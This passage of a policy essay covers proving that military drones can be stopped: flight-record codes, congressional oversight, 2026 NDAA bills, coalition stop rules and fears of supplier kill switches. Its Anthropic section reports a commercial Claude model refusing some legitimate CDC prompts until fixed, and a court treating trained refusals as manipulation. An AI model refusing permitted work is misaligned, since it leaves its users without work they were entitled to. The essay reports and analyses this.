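| Holder of the codes | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
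| The ministry | It can start at once and nothing leaves its control | The same minister is in charge of the drone crews and the archive |
| A national auditor | It answers to the legislature and can often read secret files | Foreign governments may doubt that it would embarrass its own country |
| An ally | It can compare records with what its own forces saw | It may also want to hide failures, and it may learn how often the drones fly |
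| An international body | Rivals might both accept it | States would have to create and pay for one, or persuade an existing body to take on the task |

Two rivals could also hold each other's codes, as the United States and Russia would under Perry's scheme. They would then not need to find a neutral party that both trust. Each would learn little from the other's codes until the time came to open a record. Perry's scheme hides even the number of warheads, and depositing one code a day would likewise hide the number of flights.

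The owner can send the same codes to several holders, such as its auditor, two allies and a rival, because one SHA-256 code a day comes to only about 23,000 characters a year. To replace a record unnoticed, it would then have to get all four to change their copies. But a holder can check the codes only if it has a right to see the records, so the agreement has to say how many records each holder may open in a year and how long the owner may delay before handing them over.

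## Convincing legislators

Legislators can legally require a ministry to produce most of this evidence, including test reports and flight records, and members of the relevant committees can usually read the secret parts that a public copy leaves out. But nearly everything they read comes from the department they are checking, and few of them have the time or training to spot the one row of a test report that matters.

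### What a committee can compel

A legal duty to report is the easiest tool for legislators to use. The US Congress usually puts such duties in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises most military spending. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) call the act one of the few "must-pass" bills each year, which makes it attractive to a senator whose own bill would never reach a vote. A report due on a fixed date each year also gives the committee a written record to compare with the next one. But the defence department writes the report, and officials can fill it with generalities unless the law lists what it must contain.

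In a classified briefing, officials can disclose what a published report blacks out, such as how strong the jammer was when the drone failed to stop on command. But legislators can't ask an outside engineer afterward whether the answers made sense. Committees probably get more from a briefing if staff with security clearances have read the full test report beforehand.

Auditors can choose what to examine. The Government Accountability Office looked at 10 of the Pentagon's 300 or so AI projects. Suppose a tenth of the 300 had no working stop mechanism. A random sample of 10 projects would include at least one of these about 66% of the time, and a sample of 28 would do so about 95% of the time. A committee that only wants to know whether a problem exists therefore doesn't need an audit of every project, as long as the auditors choose which ones to examine.

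Money is legislators' strongest tool, because they can make the department act before it can spend. The fiscal 2026 NDAA held back a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he gave the committees unedited video of American strikes on suspected drug boats. In early December 2026 Democrats wanted a stopgap funding bill to bar money for offensive operations against Iran while allowing self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). For the invented loitering munition, a parliament could pay for the first 200 drones and fund the next 2,000 only when an auditor confirms that testers have stopped drones running the same software version that units are flying. Members may drop such a condition if the army says it needs the drones now.

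An independent test office gives legislators a technical assessment that the weapon's own managers didn't write. Congress created the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in 1983. The armed services run most operational tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major weapons. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary.

All of these tools work less well when the executive resists. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. Executive privilege protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations, and a drone's flight recordings are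 hardly deliberations. But the manufacturer may hold the recordings, the simulator and the code, and with its contracts at stake it may well wait for permission before handing any of them over.

Whether legislators get answers also depends on party control. That same week, the White House counsel dismissed requests from House Democrats partly because they were not yet in the majority and so could not compel an answer. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and they have promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Gallego is a Democrat, so a committee chair from his party could ask his six questions again and subpoena the answers.

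### What the Pentagon already has to report

Congress has added a reporting duty on autonomous weapons in each of the last three NDAAs, as Basumallik and colleagues describe.

- The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for the change. If officials have finished the rewritten directive and kept it from the public, they still owe the committees that briefing.
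- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These have to include weapons for which officials waived the directive's reviews.
- The fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice has to be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

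The directive lets senior officials ask the deputy defense secretary for a waiver when there is an "urgent military need". A weapon that skips review for this reason is likely to go straight into a war, and the committees might not hear of it until it has been there for a month. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department also doesn't have to send a new notice if a waiver outlasts its estimated duration, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report.

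All three duties concern approvals and exemptions. A report could list a drone as approved, with the date and the officials' names, without recording whether anyone had ever stopped one in flight. To find out, a committee has to ask a further question or change the law.

### The June 2026 bills

Several senators tried to change the law within a week of one another in June 2026. Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee, introduced the bill that went furthest.

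Directive 3000.09 calls for clear *procedures* by which trained operators can deactivate functions. The Coons–Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would require the test director to ensure a "clear ability for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A checklist alone might satisfy the directive, but it would not satisfy the bill. Neither this clause nor the bill's broader clause on human intervention sets a time limit.

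The Pentagon's research and engineering chief would verify each weapon before development and again before fielding. A verification lasts three years, and in that time an army that updates its drones every two weeks would go through 78 software releases. The committee would have to ask how many of those releases testers had checked for damage to critical safety features.

The bill would also define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the directive uses but, according to the Arms Control Association, never clearly defines. It would set two levels, Level 1 for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail and Level 2 for those that pose a moderate or high risk. The text doesn't state what a person has to do at either level.

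The bill would require the defense secretary to report to the congressional defense committees every January until 2037 on "the administration of this section". It doesn't list what the report must contain, so a report that didn't mention stop tests could comply.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, put more weight on testing. Under his bill in the U.S. Senate, nobody could field an autonomous weapon that can work without human supervision unless the director of DOT&E had certified it. An independent team would first subject the weapon to jamming, spoofing and loss of communications, and testers would have to repeat the tests after any significant software update. Within 18 months, the director would publish test standards online, including benchmarks for how well people and machines work together. These standards could give outsiders the figures they now lack on how operators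 notice a problem and decide to switch a weapon off.

Kelly's stop requirement is weaker than his testing requirement. Weapons would need mechanisms for commanders or operators to end an attack "when appropriate given system design", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer that built a weapon without an antenna could argue that a stop mechanism was inappropriate for its design. The same qualification applies to the fail-safe meant to restore manual control during jamming.

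Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is meant to set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. A loitering munition that attacks only a target its operator has picked counts as semi-autonomous, so Kelly's certification would not cover it, but the operator may still need to call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target.

Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also cover software that recommends targets. A senior official would have to approve such systems in writing, after the department had set out how trained operators can deactivate or override them and "the circumstances requiring such actions". Knowing those circumstances in advance can help an operator decide faster. The bill would require a named decision-maker to have the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system,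 so an officer with the rank to order a stop but no radio link to the crew wouldn't qualify.

| | Coons–Reed | Kelly | Gillibrand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping the system | Operators keep a means to disengage or deactivate | Commanders or operators can end an attack, where the design makes that appropriate | Operators have procedures, and a named person has the practical ability |
| Who signs off | Research and engineering chief | Test director | A senior official at or above under secretary level |
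| After an update | Tests of critical safety features; new verification every three years | New tests after any significant update | Continuous monitoring |
| What Congress receives | A yearly report to 2037 | A report after a year, then every six months for five years; classified briefings twice a year | 15 days' notice before first use, with a summary of tests; a yearly briefing |

Gillibrand's advance notice is probably the most useful entry in the last row, because it is the only one that reliably reaches the committees before a system goes into use. In "extraordinary circumstances", which would usually include a war, the defense secretary could instead send it up to 48 hours after use begins.

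### The exceptions in the Coons–Reed bill

The Coons–Reed bill would exempt ten categories of system from its policy, its stop requirement and its reviews. These systems would also be exempt from the testing duty, which applies only to systems that the policy covers. Many of the categories are uncontroversial, such as unarmed drones and unguided munitions. The ones that matter here are operator-supervised defences against fast or massed attacks, a similar category for weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels, and some weapons that no human continuously monitors.

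The case for excepting the defences is speed. If a missile flies at 700 metres per second and radar picks it up 7 km away, the crew has ten seconds before it hits. The operator in the earlier example needed 18 seconds to notice a fault and decide what to do. Nobody can review each shot at that pace, and a crew that hesitates may die. The exception covers only attacks on *materiel* (equipment), and supervised weapons by definition let an operator step in and stop an attack.

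But materiel targets, such as aircraft, can have people inside. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's directive has a similar exemption, but limits it to local defence, such as protecting a staffed base or a crewed ship. The bill leaves that limit out. It also seems odd for the bill to rely on the operator's ability to step in but drop the requirement to test it. Even if a crew is too slow to approve each shot, testers can still measure how long the crew takes to halt the battery when a friendly aircraft appears. Congress could exempt these weapons from the senior-level reviews and keep the tests.

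The exception for unmonitored weapons has two more conditions. The weapon must be found "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives, and the congressional defense committees must have 30 days to object. An objection from any one of these four committees, the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, would block the exception.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, the sponsors' summary of their bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), describes a manual override that the Pentagon must keep until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". On this view, the override makes up for an unreliable machine and can be removed once the machine improves. This view has some merit, since a tired operator who stops the wrong drone does harm, and a submarine drone out of radio range can't be supervised anyway. The bill itself sets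 a higher bar than the summary, requiring systems to be "safer and more reliable" rather than "comparable".

I think the argument confuses two things, however.

Making a weapon more reliable means it fails less often, while being able to stop it limits the damage when it does fail. The ability to stop it is also useful when nothing has failed. If a ceasefire begins while a drone is in the air, even a perfectly reliable drone will carry out its attack unless someone can stop it.

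The 30-day procedure has weaknesses. A committee that does nothing has in effect consented, and Congress's August break often lasts longer than 30 days. The bill also sets no end date for the exception, so the three-year limit on verified weapons might not cover an unmonitored one. A president might also ignore an objection. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule the executive without passing a bill, and a veto by a single committee looks at least as vulnerable.

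The procedure would let legislators examine a specific weapon and ask for the evidence. If the supervised alternative works 99% of the time, the unmonitored weapon would need 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as reliable. A committee could object to any notice that reports fewer trials.

### S. 4784 and the unfinished 2027 act

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026, and the bill reached the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Arms Control Association reported that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. Arizona PBS's Cronkite News also reported that Kelly had added his provision on human responsibility.

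The committee's draft would turn the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and the Pentagon would keep records of how the weapons selected targets. If the Coons–Reed exceptions were carried over with the rest of the text, the defences and unmonitored weapons described above would be exempt from many of these requirements.

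The draft also includes an incident repository, a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version would model it on aviation safety reporting and include faults in human-machine interaction that affect an operator's control. Near misses are useful to record because they are more common than disasters. If operators stop a drone too late ten times and it hits an empty field nine times, a record of casualties would miss those nine failures. Kelly's bill would also let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. Members of Congress would learn about trends through classified briefings, so the public might learn nothing.

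The draft would have the test director check covered weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds. The same administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Since the services run most of the tests, the cut would probably fall on the people who question test plans and results. A committee might then receive just as many reports, with fewer independent judgements in them.

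The House version, H.R. 8800 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), takes a lighter approach. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Those procedures would supply the part of a stop claim that identifies who is responsible, while the Senate's text is stronger on the mechanism for stopping. The Senate's draft doesn't directly address the directive's waivers, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so it's unclear whether they would survive.

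The House passed its version of the NDAA in July, but the Senate had not passed its own by the week after the November elections (The New Arab, *What is Section 219 of the US defence bill*). After Thanksgiving, leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text (Defense Daily, *Defense Watch*). Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), and the spending totals were still unsettled in early December (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*). House members were still asking colleagues to remove an unrelated provision on cooperation with Israel (JNS, *Anti-Israel House Dems call for removal of US-Israel cooperation*).

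As of early December 2026, none of the new stop requirements was law. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and the next Congress would have to start again. The three existing reporting duties will stay in force either way.

### The approval button

Even a committee that receives every report may be looking at the wrong evidence. At a September 2026 hearing on military AI, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can't issue subpoenas or approve bills, held the hearing.

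Mysyshyn questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. The usual records can't settle this, because a log of 1,000 approvals looks the same whether the operator studied every target or none. Testers could find out by mixing wrong recommendations with real ones during an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. By the formula for test reports, 59 rejections out of 59 would support a rejection rate of 95%. Mysyshyn wanted tests to be run under realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

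Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs. A drone that behaved well in 59 flights may therefore behave badly in the sixtieth, over slightly different ground. He also said that some systems may be hard to audit afterwards, which is a reason to keep the stop function separate and simple enough to audit.

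Witnesses also described how little Congress learns after a strike. On 28 February a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American investigators concluded that US forces had probably fired it. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. When the commission met in September, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law doesn't specifically require.

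A new law may not be enough. Federal law already requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. In May the department's inspector general found that the wider programme had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. An incident repository could be neglected in the same way, so a congressional committee should ask how many entries it has received and from which units. If a force flies thousands of drones and reports no near misses in a year, it is probably failing to report them.

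### Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, ministers can send forces abroad without a vote in Parliament, and select committees can call for documents but find it hard to force a minister to hand them over. The head of the National Audit Office, however, has a legal right to see departments' records. The office could check whether a stop test took place, and the Public Accounts Committee could then question officials about the result.

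In the Netherlands, Article 100 of the constitution requires the government to inform parliament before it sends forces to uphold the international legal order, unless compelling reasons prevent it. Members have no formal veto, but they usually debate the government's letter before the troops leave. They could ask for each letter to list any autonomous weapons the force will take and how its crews can stop them. This would resemble Gillibrand's 15-day notice, but the Dutch duty to inform already exists. The main limit is that Article 100 doesn't formally cover the defence of the Netherlands or its NATO allies, where such weapons would probably be used most.

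The German budget committee, which capped the drone contracts, is closer to the American model, because it can refuse to approve the purchase.

### Questions for a committee

A committee that has an hour with a minister could learn a good deal by asking the following questions, some of which need a closed session.

- Which of our weapons can nobody recall after launch, and under which waiver or exception did each enter service? A complete list matters more than a reassuring example.
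- When did an ordinary crew last stop this weapon during an attack run? An answer about a test pilot or a workbench is an answer to a different question.
- How long do 19 in 20 stops take, from the moment the fault appears?
- How many stops failed under jamming, and how did the jammer compare with what the enemy uses? The first half can usually be public.
- Which software release did testers fly, and which one do units have today?
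- Has a reviewer or the test office ever refused or delayed a weapon because its stop was too slow? If the answer is no, members should ask to see the closest case.
- How many near misses did units report last year, and how many did operators raise on their own?
- May our auditors choose the flights whose records they open, and will the manufacturer answer them without first asking the government?
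- If the test office loses staff, which weapons will it stop checking?
- What result would make you withdraw this weapon from service? A minister who can't name one has not yet made a claim that the committee can test.

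## Convincing allies

An allied defence minister could ask most of the same questions, but nobody would have to answer. Allies also have more to lose than most legislators if the answers are wrong. A stray attack may hit their soldiers, and the enemy may retaliate against the territory a drone took off from. Bahrain, for example, hosts American forces, and on 17 November 2026 Iran launched several attack drones towards it. US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, said defenders had intercepted them. It also denied Iran's claim to have hit an American radar, according to JNS's *CENTCOM denies IRGC claim of radar strike in Bahrain* (2026).

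Allies can also share the legal blame. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another break international law can be responsible for the help it gave. Most NATO members have also joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires them to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful. Marijan wants these reviews to check that the designers of any AI-based weapon have made effective human control possible. An ally's lawyer can't check that from a written assurance that American operators can stop the drone. She needs the test results, and she needs to know whether those operators would stop it if her country asked.

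### Who can stop a coalition's drones

In August 2026 Central Command announced Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit for one-way attack drones, which fly or sail into their targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Centcom Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force*, personnel from the United States and regional partners will operate the drones, and American special operations personnel will lead a mixed staff. Voice of America reported that Bahrain joined on 30 September. The task force builds on an all-American unit that has already used a cheap drone in combat against Iran. American engineers copied that drone from Iran's Shahed-136, according to Mishra's *US CENTCOM launches multinational attack drone task force in West Asia*.

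The announcement doesn't say who can order a drone to stop, or whether a drone can receive that order after launch. Suppose an American crew launches a drone from Bahrain, and the target turns out to be beside a patrol boat from a third partner. The American commander could presumably order the crew to call off the attack. It's much less clear what the Bahraini officer on the staff or the captain of the boat could do.

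Coalition air campaigns offer a partial model, since each country usually posts a "red card holder" to the headquarters, an officer who can refuse a mission on that country's behalf. But a red card normally covers only the holder's own forces, and he uses it before the strike. A Bahraini red card holder could probably keep Bahraini crews out of a mission, and might be able to refuse a launch from Bahraini soil. He couldn't order an American crew to break off an attack run unless the United States had agreed to that beforehand, and it has traditionally kept command of its own forces.

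Even with that authority, the liaison officer might be too late. Suppose the invented loitering munition, with its 40-second attack run at 50 metres per second, heads for an allied patrol. The patrol needs 8 seconds to notice and 10 to reach the liaison officer by radio. He needs 5 more to get the operator to press stop, and the command takes 5 to arrive and take effect. The total is 28 seconds, so the patrol is safe only if the munition goes wrong in the first 600 m of its 2,000 m run. If the liaison officer has his own stop button and presses it within 2 seconds, the limit moves to 750 m. If the patrol has to go through its national headquarters first, which might add 15 seconds, the total is 43 seconds and the attack is over before the command takes effect. The direct radio line therefore matters more than the button, because it saves 15 seconds and the button saves 3.

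A state that gives buttons to several partners must decide how many of them have to agree. Suppose three partners watch every attack. Each one stops 80% of the attacks that should be stopped and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, and the enemy has a 1% chance of stealing any given partner's codes during the campaign. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule for stopping | Bad attacks stopped | Good attacks stopped by mistake | Chance that the enemy can stop attacks |
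| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one partner | 99.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | Under 0.001% | 0.0001% |

Partners who watch the same blurred video will tend to make the same mistake, so the first column is too generous to the one-partner rule. The two-partner rule also takes longer, because the first partner has to wait for a second opinion. Requiring all partners to agree before stopping a weapon would be a bad idea. When the United States stationed Thor nuclear missiles in England around 1960, a British and an American officer each held a key, and a launch needed both. That is sensible for firing a weapon, but the same rule for stopping one would let either country keep the attack going by refusing to agree.

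Commanders would hate to lose 5.9% of good attacks, or about one in 17. A compromise would let any partner stop attacks near its own troops or territory, where it can probably also see the situation best, and leave decisions about other attacks to the crew's own commanders.

### Sharing tests

Allies can support a stronger reliability claim by pooling their test results. If each of three countries flies 20 switch-off trials of the same drone without a failure, each can claim a reliability of only 0.86 at 95% confidence. Together, the 60 flights support a claim of 0.95. Pooling makes sense for the radio link and the controls, provided that all three countries flew the same software release in the same conditions. It makes less sense for the operators, because crews train differently and may work in a second language, so each country should test its own.

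Under *mutual recognition*, countries accept each other's tests without repeating them. NATO members already do something similar for manufacturing. Under a long-standing NATO standard, one country's inspectors can check the quality of work at a local factory on behalf of another country that is buying from it. Stop tests would be harder to recognise, because the two countries would first have to agree on the jamming and workload to test under and on what counts as a failure. Marijan suggests that states agree on common definitions and standards so that they measure reliability in similar ways. She has rivals in mind as much as allies, but allies could start sooner.

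NATO has made some progress towards a shared vocabulary. Its 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use, including governability, which covers stopping a system in much the same words as the Pentagon's "governable" principle. The allies then created a review board for data and AI and asked it to draft a certification standard. A revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI, partly built on test centres linked to NATO's innovation accelerator. The published summaries of both strategies don't specify a number of trials or a time limit for stopping a system, and they don't oblige any member to accept another's test results. NATO itself owns few weapons, so any proof that they can be switched off would still have to come from the governments that own them.

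Recognition also needs a check, because an ally that accepts every certificate won't find out when one is wrong. It could repeat 20 of its partner's trials and object if it sees three or more failures. A drone that stops 80% of the time would fail this check about 79% of the time, and one that just meets the claimed 95% would fail it about 8% of the time. Because a mistaken objection would be awkward between allies, the agreement should treat an objection as a reason for more flights before anybody makes an accusation.

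Joint trials go further, since the ally's own crews fly the drone and its own officers watch. Most of the demonstration protocol described earlier would work here, and allies can come back every year. A liaison officer posted to the unit sees even more, including ordinary days when nobody is staging a demonstration. If he can also use the stop function during drills, he can find out whether it works for him.

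Rules on secret information limit all of these channels. American officials decide country by country which classified military information a foreign government may receive, and export controls cover much technical data that isn't classified. Security agreements also usually forbid the recipient to pass information to a third country without the owner's consent.

| Channel | What the ally can learn | What release rules are likely to remove |
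| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared test data | How often the stop worked in each condition | The jammer's strength, and perhaps the whole row on jamming |
| Mutual recognition | That the drone passed an agreed test | The individual results behind the certificate |
| Joint trials | How the drone responds to the ally's own crews | Jamming copied from secret intelligence, and any software kept for American units |
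| Liaison officer | What crews do from day to day | Screens and rooms closed to foreigners |

The problem is worse with several allies. If Britain is allowed to see five of the six rows in the earlier test matrix and Bahrain four, a report for both can include only the rows they are both allowed to see, which could be as few as three. The United States could write two reports, but then the two partners couldn't compare them.

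If an ally brings its own jammer to the trial, the owner doesn't have to reveal what it knows about enemy jammers, and the ally knows exactly how hard the test was. The owner does have to accept that the ally will learn what strength of jamming defeats the drone. A liaison officer can also press a stop button without seeing the code behind it, so officials can let allies use the function while keeping its design secret.

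### The fear that the supplier holds the switch

A country that buys a weapon may instead fear that someone else can disable it. In early 2025, as relations between Washington and its allies soured, a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold abroad. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) linked the fear to the Trump administration's stance on the war in Ukraine, which had led buyers to wonder how Washington might coerce them in a future conflict.

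The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. By then, two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter needs, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Two of the buyers had already responded to the rumours. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's defence chief, was more careful and said there was "no indication that this is possible", according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

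Nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and a seller would be taking an enormous commercial risk by hiding one. But the denials don't prove much, because the Pentagon and the manufacturer are interested parties, and neither the Belgian nor the Swiss statement, as reported, explains how the government checked. Proving that no switch exists is much harder than proving that one works. Fifty-nine clean flights are good evidence that a stop command works, but almost none against a hidden command that nobody sent. If the trigger were a secret 64-bit code, a tester who tried a million codes a second for a year would have roughly one chance in 600,000 of finding it.

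Inspecting source code helps a buyer only if the buyer knows that the same code is running in the aircraft. A centre in England began examining equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2010. In 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre still couldn't confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. A buyer can avoid this problem by compiling the code itself and installing the result, but few suppliers of advanced weapons will hand over the code.

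Vansina also mentioned that the F-35 programme relies on spare parts circulating between the countries that use it. A supplier could therefore put pressure on a user by holding back parts, without needing a switch. This couldn't stop an attack in progress, because the aircraft would keep flying for a while, but over a long war it could matter more than a switch. The programme office also gave assurances in 2025 that it would provide the "full functionality and support" that users need, but these are promises about its future conduct, which a buyer couldn't confirm by inspecting the aircraft.

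### What the Anthropic case shows about deployed AI

The Pentagon has itself worried that a supplier could switch off its AI. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during operations. Anthropic told a court in April that it had no kill switch and could not see the technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

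The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) gives the fullest account. On this record, once Anthropic hands over the model, it has no technical means to see the military's prompts or to "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anybody uses it. The limits that started the dispute were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

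Much of this comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector business, and the order describes no independent inspection. The statement is stronger evidence than the F-35 denials because the Pentagon, which ran the systems in question, had every reason to challenge it but offered no evidence of a way for Anthropic to get in. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and dealt only with the risk in updates. Sceptics should look for this kind of concession, but this one covers only Anthropic. The companies that host the model on their computers can presumably turn it off.

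The Pentagon's remaining argument was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The judge answered that many suppliers could try to add unwanted functions in an update, so the risk didn't set Anthropic apart. That may be a good answer in a dispute about one company, but it will reassure a foreign buyer less, because the risk applies to every supplier the buyer has.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a different statute. It ruled 2–1 that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, within the meaning of that law, by training it to refuse certain tasks (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The majority found the company's good intentions irrelevant because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain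 Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning doesn't depend on a remote switch. A model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it even with no connection to its maker. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, though no one had triggered the refusals remotely. A buyer who asks only whether the maker can switch the system off could truthfully be told no and still own a system that refuses to work at a bad moment.

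### Terms for an agreement

If a state shows its allies that it can stop a drone remotely, an ally hosting the drone will probably be relieved, but an ally thinking of buying it will want to know who else can send the order. The owner therefore has to prove to a buyer that the right people can stop the drone and that others can't. The second can't be fully proved, but a buyer can make a hidden way to stop the drone less likely and limit the harm if one exists.

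Separate national keys do much of the work. They use the same kind of digital signature as attestation.

1. The buyer generates a pair of matching keys on its own equipment. The secret key never leaves the country.
2. Its technicians load the public key into each drone and delete any key that the manufacturer installed.
3. To stop a drone, an operator sends an order signed with the secret key. The order includes the time and the drone's number, so that nobody can record it and use it again.
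4. The drone checks the signature against the public keys it holds and ignores an order that doesn't match.
5. During acceptance trials, the manufacturer tries to stop a drone with its old key. The drone should carry on to the marker.

In a coalition, technicians can add a partner's public key to a drone before a mission and have it expire afterwards. The key should authorise only a stop, so that a thief could use it to spoil attacks but not to redirect the drone. The White House memorandum's rule against outsiders disabling American systems names only companies and adversaries. An ally is neither, so the rule seems to allow partner keys, though a cautious official might read it more broadly.

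The rest of the agreement could contain the following.

- A list of everyone who can stop the drone, disable it or make it refuse a task, with the route each would use. This should cover manufacturers, hosting companies and anything the software has learned to refuse. A false entry would then be a breach of contract.
- Who may stop what in a coalition, including whether the host country can stop attacks launched from its soil.
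- Notice of every change, perhaps 30 days for a routine release and a few hours for an urgent fix, with the retests the owner has run. The notice has to come from whoever controls the software. For Falcon Strike's partners, that could turn out to be the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, not Central Command.
- A right to refuse a release and keep the old one, with support for a fixed period. Otherwise a supplier could impose new behaviour by withdrawing the old version.
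- A right to test at any time, with the ally's own crews, conditions and jammer, and to give the results to its own parliament.
- A stock of spare parts and other essentials inside the buyer's borders, large enough to outlast a quarrel.
- Where the codes that seal the flight records are kept, and who may open the records.

The supplier will object to some of this, sometimes in good faith. The United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution, and a hostile government then inherited them. A supplier may want a switch in the drones it exports in case the same thing happens again. It could openly ask for a key that works only if the drones enter the supplier's airspace, for example. Many buyers would refuse, and a drone that relies on satellite navigation could be tricked into obeying the key elsewhere. But a buyer who knows about the key can negotiate the price accordingly,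 test the key and plan around it.

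## Showing a rival without exposing a weakness

An ally would probably use a list of everyone who can stop a drone to protect its soldiers, but a rival could use it to decide whom to bribe, which radio to jam and which signal to forge. Yet the rival has the strongest reason to want proof that the drone can be stopped, because an unintended attack would probably land on its side of the border.

For the invented loitering munition, most of the details that would convince a sceptical rival would also help it in a war.

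| Detail | Why the rival would ask for it | How it could use the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time a stop takes | To work out whether a warning could reach the operator soon enough | Not much, unless it can also distract the operator |
| Radio frequencies | To check that a signal came before the drone turned away | To jam them |
| Form of the command | To check that the signal was a stop order | To forge one, if the drone's checks are weak |
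| Test results under jamming | To learn whether the stop works in a war zone | To learn how strong a jammer it needs |
| Lost-link behaviour | To learn what the drone does when no order can arrive | To turn the drone back by jamming it, if that is how it behaves |

The last row is the most awkward for the owner. A truthful answer exposes a weakness if the drone turns back when it loses contact, and confirms the rival's fear if it carries on.

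### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. They use a model in which one state might arm in secret and the other might watch it.

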